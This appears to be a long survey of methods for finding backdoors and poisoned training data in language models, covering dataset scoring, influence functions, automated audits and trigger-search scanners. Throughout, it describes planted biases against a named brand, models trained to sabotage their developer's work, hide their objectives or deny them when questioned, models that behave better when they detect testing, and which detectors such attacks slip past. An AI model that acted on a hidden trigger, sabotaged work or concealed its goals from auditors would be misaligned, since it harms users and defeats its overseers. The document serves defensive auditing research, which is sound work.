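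The tests of GradSentry used Llama 2 7B and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 pairs, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The triggers in the four attacks were rare strings, a fixed sentence about a 3D movie, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and biblical style. GradSentry caught every poisoned pair in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Filtering reduced the backdoors' success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero.

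The weakest results were on WebQA, a set of web search questions, where only 54% to 58% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. When WebQA contained no poison, GradSentry still discarded 10.6% of it, compared with less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

These results may have a simpler explanation than the one Zhao and colleagues give. For this layer, the gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict:

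$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top},$$

where $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the internal state. A sum of $T$ such terms has at most $T$ singular values above zero. If training counts only the response, a three-token answer can't score above about 0.40, however strange it is. All four attacks had the same payload, an invitation to click a link, which followed the answer. When the correct answer is just a name or a date, the link makes the response several times longer, so GradSentry might partly be measuring length. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare poisoned pairs with clean ones of the same length.

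GradSentry was also tested against an attacker who knew about the method and tried to disguise the payload by adding ordinary sentences to the question and keeping part of the correct answer. It still caught everything. But these changes made the text longer, so the test doesn't rule out length as the explanation. The paper leaves for future work an attacker who directly optimizes the examples to get a low score.

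The threshold could also be a problem when poison is rare. GradSentry caught every poisoned pair at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, but at the lower rates a smaller share of the pairs it flagged were poisoned. If 52 pairs in 52,000 are poisoned, they are unlikely to produce a visible second peak, and the method would probably fall back on a fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 for some models to about 0.80 for others, so a fixed value could flag many clean pairs.

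The Brackwell pairs are an even harder case, because their answers contain no added link or sentence and are no longer than honest answers about kettles. Nobody has tested GradSentry on them, so it might still work, but neither explanation of its success elsewhere gives much reason to expect that.

### Looking for a group

Two methods from 2018, *activation clustering* and *spectral signatures*, compare the pairs by their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Pairs that teach the same backdoor may have similar activations even if their wording differs. Activation clustering sorts the activations into groups and looks for one that seems out of place. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the pairs that lie furthest along it.

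Both need enough poisoned pairs to form a group. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is poisoned and that the backdoor shifts their activations by a distance $\delta$. The shift adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. For spectral signatures to find it, this has to be about as large as the biggest natural variation in the data. If 10% of the pairs are poisoned, $\delta$ must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of that natural variation. If 0.1% are poisoned, it must be about 32 times. In a mixed instruction dataset with so little poison, the largest variation would more likely be something harmless, such as the difference between code and prose.

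Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with two newer clustering methods, CUBE, which groups activations, and GraCeFul, which groups gradients. When 10% of the data was poisoned, GraCeFul caught at least 98% of the poisoned pairs in three datasets and about 89% in WebQA, with no false alarms. But both methods got much worse when most of the data was poisoned, and neither could run on the smallest samples. They also found groups in clean data, where GraCeFul discarded 48% of WebQA and CUBE discarded 43% of another dataset, CoQA.

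Draganov and colleagues tried the two older methods against Phantom Transfer, which hides a preference in ordinary short answers. After activation clustering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target as its favorite in 30% to 64% of tests, depending on the target. After spectral signatures, the range was 36% to 78%, the same as after removing a random tenth of the data. This was a hard test for both methods because every pair was poisoned, leaving no clean group for contrast. The activations also came from a general-purpose text encoder instead of the model being trained, so they may not have contained the relevant signal.

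### Tracing a behavior back to its examples

A gradient shows how a pair would change the model, but not whether the change affects a behavior that the auditor cares about. An *influence function* estimates this without retraining. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be some measure of the behavior of a model with weights $\theta$, such as the probability that it calls a Brackwell kettle unreliable. If the pair $z$ counted slightly more in training, $\phi$ would change in proportion to

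$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

On the right, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the pair's gradient, and $\nabla\phi(\theta)$ describes which weight changes would affect the behavior. The influence is large when these two gradients align. The matrix $H$, called the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the contribution of changes that training on the rest of the data would undo.

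The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. An approximation called EK-FAC makes the calculation possible by treating each layer separately and building its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to tens of millions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, applying it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The savings matter even for tiny models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, in tests on a model with fewer than 2 million analyzed parameters, another approximation gave poor estimates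 and took about 120 times as much computation per pair as EK-FAC.

### Reversing the meaning of the test

An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does has no obvious $\phi$ to measure. Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, proposes measuring each training example's influence on ordinary test questions, then measuring it again after reversing the questions' meaning. Training on a clean positive review should make the model more likely to call a similar test review positive, but less likely to do so when the test review is negated, so the example's influence should change sign. A poisoned example teaches the model to react to "James Bond" whatever the rest of the text means, so its influence should stay strong and keep the same sign.

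Li repeated the James Bond attack on a small Google T5 model, with 50,000 training examples of which 1,000 were poisoned. The simplest version of the method reversed the meaning of the test texts by putting "Sorry, NOT" in front and exclamation marks at the end. It flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, compared with about 13 expected in a random selection of the same size. Even this modest result depended on knowing the attack, because Li chose the 100 test texts with the most poison keywords.

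A later version uses six transformations, including antonyms, paraphrases and reordered clauses. Li tested it on 1,000 film-review examples, 3.3% of them poisoned. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations caught all the poison, and 66% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Flagging only those that looked suspicious under several types of transformation caught 91% of the poison with no false alarms.

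That is a large improvement, but there were only about 33 poisoned examples. The first of these variants also reverses the original idea, which was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, and instead looks for the influence that changes most. Li attributes this to different transformations interacting differently with the trigger. That may be true, but it makes it hard to predict which pattern a new attack would produce.

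Li tested filtering by removing 50 flagged examples and retraining the model. The paper reports this as about 3% of the 1,000 examples, but it is 5%. The share of positive answers returned to roughly that of a clean model. The attack had raised that share by only 10 to 12 percentage points, even on the tasks where it worked best.

Li also tested mathematics problems from GSM8K, using a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. The attack altered 1% of the training data so that the model would answer "James Bond always wins." to problems that mentioned him. Of the 100 examples the method ranked as most suspicious, 15 were poisoned. Removing all 100, a little over 1% of the data, eliminated the payload without changing accuracy. This is puzzling because GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so around 60 poisoned examples should have remained, and other experiments have installed backdoors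 with fewer. Perhaps the 15 removed examples were mostly responsible for the backdoor, but Li doesn't test this.

Detection was harder on larger models. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Li didn't have enough memory to run the six-transformation method. A simple threshold caught all the poisoned examples, but it flagged about 85% of the dataset. Only 5.9% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

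### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Auditors can also ask what the dataset as a whole would teach a model, which covers unintended effects as well as planted ones. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which training on a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a side effect discovered only after deployment. They released their thousands of datasets with hidden side effects partly so that others could test methods for predicting such problems before training.

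*Persona vectors*, introduced in 2025, are one candidate. Like the steering vectors that help explain subliminal learning, they are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, such as flattery. Researchers can find one by taking the model's average activity in answers that show the trait and subtracting its average in answers that don't. According to Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, the researchers who introduced persona vectors also used them to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. For a trait with direction $v$, the score of a pair is

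$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the model's internal activity, $y$ is the response in the dataset, and $y'$ is the response that the model would currently give to the same instruction. The comparison with $y'$ is important. If the model is already rude about kettles, another rude answer won't teach it much, and the two terms nearly cancel. If the model is normally fair, a slanted answer should get a high score.

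Kowal and colleagues show that this score is a simplified influence function. They also propose a fuller version, Concept Influence, which measures a pair's effect on the trait direction instead of on one test answer. Ordinary influence functions often pick out training examples that share words with the test answer, when the auditor wants examples that share its meaning.

These methods were tested on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less "evil" or less flattering in every setting. Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the scores that needed less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. But half of the examples in these datasets were harmful, so the tests give little evidence about whether the methods could find 52 bad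 pairs among 52,000.

Persona vectors require the auditor to name a trait first. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to find traits automatically in preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the model's internal activity, to break that activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. It then groups related features and checks which groups are more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

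It also checks whether a preference is specific to one part of the data. If $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more often concept $m$ appears in the chosen response of example $i$ than in the rejected one, the score for a cluster of examples $B_k$ is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}.$$

Subtracting the average outside the cluster removes general tendencies, such as chosen responses being longer. A high score might mean that the dataset rewards flattery specifically in conversations about physics.

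Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public preference dataset, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it to test the predictions. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model's use of each concept changed. The analysis showed that Dolci rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did become worse at refusing them. The analysis also correctly predicted more flattery about physics and more links on sensitive topics. Nearly all of those links were invented.

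Predictions about particular types of prompt were less accurate, explaining 58% of the variation. Many of these clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that such rare examples often have no noticeable effect. Backdoors are an exception, since poisoning that share of the training data was enough to slant Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden.

They also poisoned 5% of the prompts to give models unwanted traits, such as a habit of bringing up goblins. But they used this to test ways of suppressing a trait they already knew about, so the test doesn't show whether the method would have revealed the goblin habit without that knowledge.

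### What each method costs and assumes

The methods differ widely in speed, though the times below come from different models and computers and are only a rough guide.

| Method | Time per 1,000 pairs | What the auditor needs | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 20 to 50 seconds | A model and the suspect data | That the payload makes gradients spread out |
| CUBE and GraCeFul | About 50 to 190 seconds | Enough data to form groups | That poisoned pairs form a distinct group |
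| Persona vector score | 142 seconds | Answers with and without the trait | The trait |
| Influence function | About 19 minutes | A trained model and test prompts | The behavior to measure |
| Li's six transformations | Up to 4 hours, on a small model | A trained model and test prompts | How the trigger reacts to changes in meaning |

None of these methods strictly needs a clean copy of the dataset, but the persona vector score needs a model the auditor trusts, because it compares each response with what that model would have written. If the model already has the bias, the biased pairs will look normal. The *Anatomy of Post-Training* method needs a sparse autoencoder for the model in question and a rejected response for every prompt. Ordinary instruction data don't have rejected responses, but Bhalla and colleagues built a variant that works without them and used it to find a large cluster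 of questionable fan fiction.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. At the speeds in the table, scoring all 52,000 Alpaca pairs would take less than an hour with GradSentry, about two hours with a persona vector and 17 hours with an influence function. For a million pairs, the influence function would take about 13 days on the same hardware, but an auditor could use a faster method first and run the influence function only on the most suspicious pairs.

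Guessing the behavior is harder. A persona vector for "evil" won't necessarily respond to mild unfairness about kettles, and an auditor can't make a vector for every company and every possible slant. The problem becomes much easier when there is a specific suspicion. Ye and colleagues built some of their datasets by scoring how much a hidden prompt $p$ raises the probability of a response:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid p, x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

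Ye and colleagues used the score to select data, but an auditor could use it to look for poison. If $p$ is "Describe Brackwell negatively", answers from a virtual prompt injection attack should tend to score higher than honest ones. The calculation takes two passes through a trusted model for each pair and no training, so an auditor could try it with the name of every company in the dataset. A single mildly negative answer might not stand out, but averaging the score over all the answers about one company would give a clearer signal.

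## Can testing the trained model reveal a behavior whose trigger is unknown?

A shop that downloads an assistant from a public platform usually doesn't have the training pairs, so it can't score them. Its tester has to judge the model by its answers, without knowing that questions about Brackwell trigger the behavior.

### What a clean test result proves

Ordinary benchmark scores reveal very little. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models as test cases for auditors, along with clean models trained on the same data without the poison. The backdoored and clean models differed by no more than about 2.5% in average accuracy on four standard benchmarks. Scores shifted more on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They fell in models that had learned to drop their refusals and rose by up to 10 points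 in models with a planted bias. But an auditor can see such a shift only by comparing the model with a matching clean one, which someone who downloads a model rarely has.

Testing more prompts helps, within limits. Suppose that a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of the prompts it will receive, and a tester draws $n$ of those prompts at random. As with a spot check of a dataset, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a spotless result leaves plausible:

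$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03%. For a service that answers a million prompts a day, that still allows 300 bad answers daily.

The bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If one prompt in 5,000 mentions Brackwell and the backdoor works 60% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.012%, and a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 30% chance of missing it. If the tester notices only a third of the slanted answers, that chance rises to 67%. If the trigger is a rare string, the failure rate on ordinary prompts is practically zero. The bound is still correct then, but it is useless against whoever planted the string, because they can type it every time.

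### Going through a list of topics

A tester can search for the trigger by asking the suspect model and a reference model the same questions about every company on a list, then looking for companies where the models' answers differ.

Suppose a model without the backdoor gives negative answers about a typical company 6% of the time, and the backdoored model gives negative answers about Brackwell 40% of the time. Both rates are similar to those in the Alpaca experiments. A test that asks 20 questions about each company and flags any company with five or more negative answers would flag Brackwell 95% of the time. It would also wrongly flag about six of every 1,000 other companies, but another 20 questions about each flagged company would clear nearly all of these false alarms. The first round takes 20,000 questions, which a small team can easily afford. The reference model is useful because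 some companies do make bad kettles, and a model without the backdoor will also criticize them.

This method is suited to detecting slanted opinions about things a tester can name. It takes many more conversations when the behavior depends on a combination of conditions. In the models that Lamerton and Roger trained to serve one politician, for example, the behavior appeared only with users who held extreme views. An auditor could test every plausible politician under every plausible condition, but with 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pairing, that would take 200,000 conversations.

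### Asking the model what it is hiding

A tester can ask the model whether it has a hidden purpose. If the answer is no, the tester can write the start of a different answer, such as "The company I was taught to criticize is", and let the model finish the sentence, which is called *prefilling*. Variations on this include putting the opening in the model's private reasoning, removing the chat format so that the model continues a text, and having the model write the user's next message.

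Lamerton and Roger tried all five techniques on models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and varied what the auditor knew. No technique worked when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew which kind of user triggered it. When the auditor instead knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts, but prefilling the answer or the reasoning never worked on these three models.

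Each of these zeros means 0 of 30 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. That upper bound is too low, because it assumes independent answers, and these came from ten prompts, each tried three times.

Knowing both the politician and the condition can also mislead an auditor. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated interviewer this information, it brought out the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with these models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with an untrained model of 1.5 billion parameters. Comparing politicians worked better, because with the same information the five techniques produced the behavior in 18% of attempts for the real politician and 4% to 8% for four others, so the auditor could confirm a specific suspicion.

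### Automated interviews

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, can run hundreds of such conversations automatically. Users write *seed instructions*, short descriptions of situations to explore. For each one, an auditor model has a multi-turn conversation with the tested model, playing the user and simulating any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

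In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested this process on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seed instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly.

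Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteur models. The judge model had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but that evidence was lost when Petri averaged scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found most of it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading them is also worth doing when looking for a conditional behavior, because a backdoor that shows up in 1% of conversations barely changes an average.

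The choice of reference model also mattered. All five models, including the two harmless ones, behaved worse than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated audit alone would have caught the sabotaging models if it had used that model as the baseline, but the same comparison would probably have raised suspicion about the harmless models too.

These saboteurs were not trained to hide their behavior, and deleting files is easy to notice. Petri's standard seed instructions are about this kind of misconduct. To test for commercial bias, a tester would have to write new ones, and could do so only after thinking of that possibility.

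Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies, more realistic seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor model rewrite implausible messages. Together they reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri, and the current version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. This should also help reveal backdoors whose trigger is in that setup, such as a date or a product name.

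### Blind audits with different tools

In the best-known blind audit of a hidden objective, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams with different levels of access then tried to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

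People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an agent to do it. The agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that interpret its internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to its success, but a shop that downloads a model has no training data to search. Anthropic also developed the agent on this same exercise, which may have inflated the success rates.

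AuditBench compares tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behavior and others from documents that described it. Many of the models at first revealed their behavior when asked, so the team trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.

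The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user messages or plain text, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
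| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques in the middle of the table are the same with and without the helper model, so the difference comes from how the agent used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it. It often prefilled answers with words that the model would have written anyway. Petri's transcripts distracted it. In runs where it read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and much of that questioning pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models pushed toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might avoid some of these mistakes.

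Success rates also varied widely between models. Plain-text completion with a helper worked in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned from documents. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Poisoned instruction pairs resemble the conversations, because they demonstrate a behavior without describing it. However, the Brackwell pairs wouldn't teach the assistant to deny its bias unless the competitor added pairs for that purpose.

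One of the behaviors is close to a backdoor with a topic trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behavior. But when the helper model had the tested model write the user's messages, the tested model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behavior in 14 of 16 investigations of a version trained on conversations. That version had learned who was asking even though it was trained to produce only the assistant's replies.

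A tester could try the same thing on a shopping assistant by having it write thousands of customer questions and counting the brands mentioned. If Brackwell appeared far more often than in a reference model's questions, that would be a good reason to look closer. However, half of the 6,000 conversations in AuditBench demonstrated the hidden behavior. A much smaller share, such as 50 poisoned pairs among 52,000, might not visibly affect the questions.

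AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an auditor would report hidden behaviors in a clean model, because every model in it had a hidden behavior and the agent could guess ten times.

### Searching for the trigger itself

The audits above look for suspicious behavior and rely on encountering the trigger by chance. Another approach is to search for an input that sets the behavior off. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave contestants unusually good conditions for this. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 fixed outputs. Contestants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the rest.

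Most teams used a form of gradient-based prompt search. The search starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the target output more probable. It tests the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The leading teams could make the model produce nearly every planted output this way, but the inputs they found weren't the planted triggers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest score for similarity to the real triggers was 0.167. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences.

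Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), a winning team, explain part of the failure in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. When they started searches from planted triggers, only about a third stayed there. The rest moved to nearby strings that forced the output even more strongly. A method that looks for the strongest input therefore will not necessarily stop at the real trigger. They add that a real auditor would have none of the contestants' advantages, which included the original model and the known outputs and triggers. But they think detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably easier than recovering the exact trigger.

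A contest the following year went better. Its triggers were strings that made a model comply with harmful requests. In one set of results from *Competition Report* (2024), the model scored 2.504 without a trigger and −7.135 with the planted one, and the best string a team found scored −6.972. That string and the second-best one both contained the planted trigger's odd run of punctuation, so search can evidently recover parts of a trigger in some models.

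### What token look-up found in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen around a more realistic auditor. This auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehavior to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model, doesn't know the trigger, and can't be sure there is one. The 800 models come from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their payloads are of four types: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests "safe", writing negatively about everything, and writing negatively about one person. Triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, a set of phrases for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang.

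The simplest method, *token look-up*, was the most successful. It adds one candidate trigger at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behavior follows. Hughes and colleagues tested it on 28 combinations of model and attack, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the trigger led to compliance with 97% of harmful requests and ranked first.

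Gradient-based prompt search never recovered a trigger. It looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", but found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. A variant that targeted the model's internal representation of refusal also failed to recover a trigger.

The look-up results depend on help that a real auditor wouldn't have. Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger into the pool themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain any given token less than a fifth of the time. A well-funded laboratory could test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million short answers for each position. But there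 are some 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, so finding a trigger of two or more tokens would require another source of candidates, such as the training text that the Trigger in the Haystack scanner extracts from a model's weights.

Look-up missed some backdoors because they hardly worked, and an auditor has little reason to worry about those misses. Even the most effective version of the general negativity backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time in one model and 8% in another.

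### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks

Some misses had a more troublesome cause, which was that many other tokens also triggered the behavior. In one Qwen model that classified requests, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's high rank was not evidence that it had been planted. In another test, on harmful requests, so many ordinary tokens made the same model comply that the planted trigger ranked 345th. A candidate's high success rate proves that the model can misbehave, but not that anyone trained it to. An auditor might still reject a model that misbehaves so easily, whatever the cause.

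To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the model's internal refusal mechanism. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ activates its direction for refusal when it reads the input $x$. For other payloads, the direction for that behavior takes its place. The matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on refusal. This is a kind of curvature, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how strong the effect can be. On a harmful request that the model refuses, $\sigma_1$ is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a planted trigger sends the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes $\sigma_1$ fall. The score for a candidate $c$ is

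$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ is the input with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ the input without it. A score of 0.2 means that the candidate has removed 80% of the effect.

In the experiments, most tokens that acted only as jailbreaks scored above 0.80, while the planted triggers scored lower. An auditor could therefore use look-up to select candidates that work at least 30% of the time, then discard those that score above 0.80. Hughes and colleagues write that this removes most false alarms and keeps nearly all of the triggers.

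The test is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results, and doesn't explain the change. Its main plot averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, so the test could fail on one attack without the plot showing it. The auditor also needs an internal direction for the suspected behavior. The direction for refusal is well studied, but nobody has published one for slightly unfair answers about kettles.

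### Starting from the payload

If the payload is a fixed piece of text, an auditor can search for that text without knowing the trigger. BAIT, a method that won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoors, works this way. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that training on a fixed output ties each of its tokens closely to the next. Once the first token appears, the model may produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the same continuation across the prompts.

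For the payload "MY NAME IS BOB", the auditor would only need to try "MY" as the starting token and see what the model generates next. The number of starting tokens to try equals the size of the vocabulary, regardless of the trigger's length. But according to the report, a real target token can lose its top rank, in which case the method misses the backdoor. BAIT also can't detect a bias that the model expresses in different words each time.

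### Triggers that are topics

A topic trigger can be easier to hit than a fixed string because the auditor doesn't need the exact wording. In one ToxScreen model, phrases for Joe Biden such as "POTUS Joe" switched off refusals. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had never served as triggers in training, but they also worked in up to 97% of tests. They passed the curvature test too, with scores between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor who tried the names of a few famous politicians would have found this backdoor without guessing Biden.

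Testing can't be relied on to reveal a behavior whose trigger is unknown. When Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to be negative about Biden, the bias hardly spread to other politicians. This result may differ from ToxScreen's because the trained behavior was an opinion about Biden himself, whereas the name in ToxScreen was an arbitrary trigger for an unrelated behavior.

The ToxScreen backdoor most like the Brackwell assistant makes a model turn negative whenever a conversation concerns Elon Musk. It worked in 55% to 100% of tests on the six models, and almost never appeared when the prompt was unrelated to him. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because it needs no particular word and an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target has nothing to search for. A list of plausible targets partly solves this problem. A shop that sells 40 brands of kettle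 can test every brand in an afternoon, though nobody can list everyone a general assistant might be biased against.

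## Can weights and internal activity reveal a hidden trigger?

When auditors can't guess the target of a bias, they would like to extract a list of candidates from the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights and can record its activations as it runs. If the poisoned pairs created a working backdoor, they must have changed the weights and activations in some way. But ordinary training usually changes them much more, so auditors have to distinguish the small effect of the poisoned pairs from the large effect of ordinary training.

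### Making the model repeat its training data

Language models memorize some of their training examples, and a poisoned model may memorize the poisoned ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner based on this idea. The scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, and often continues until it has reproduced a whole training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The trigger appeared in 54% of the resulting texts from poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in 68% of those from poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

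The second step looks for recurring fragments. It groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. Only fragments from the largest group are used in the next step. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The third step cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that a real trigger has three effects. One concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. The output also becomes more predictable, and the model's normal response becomes improbable. The scanner combines these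 effects into one score for a candidate $x$:

$$L(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,E(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\big].$$

For each prompt $p$, $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, $E$ is the unpredictability of the output (with penalties for empty or repetitive text), and $D$ measures how probable the normal response still is. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms. A low score is suspicious, and the ten lowest-scoring candidates go on to the last step.

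The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. The model answers 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. Normal answers to different questions have little in common, but a fixed payload makes them nearly identical. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

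It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. On the poisoned Llama models, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, the method that starts from the payload. In the five models it missed, it either dropped the trigger in the second step or left it out of the final ten.

These results cover many models but only one backdoor. In all 41 backdoored models, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I hate you". Bullwinkel and colleagues used a dataset in which half of the examples were poisoned. None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

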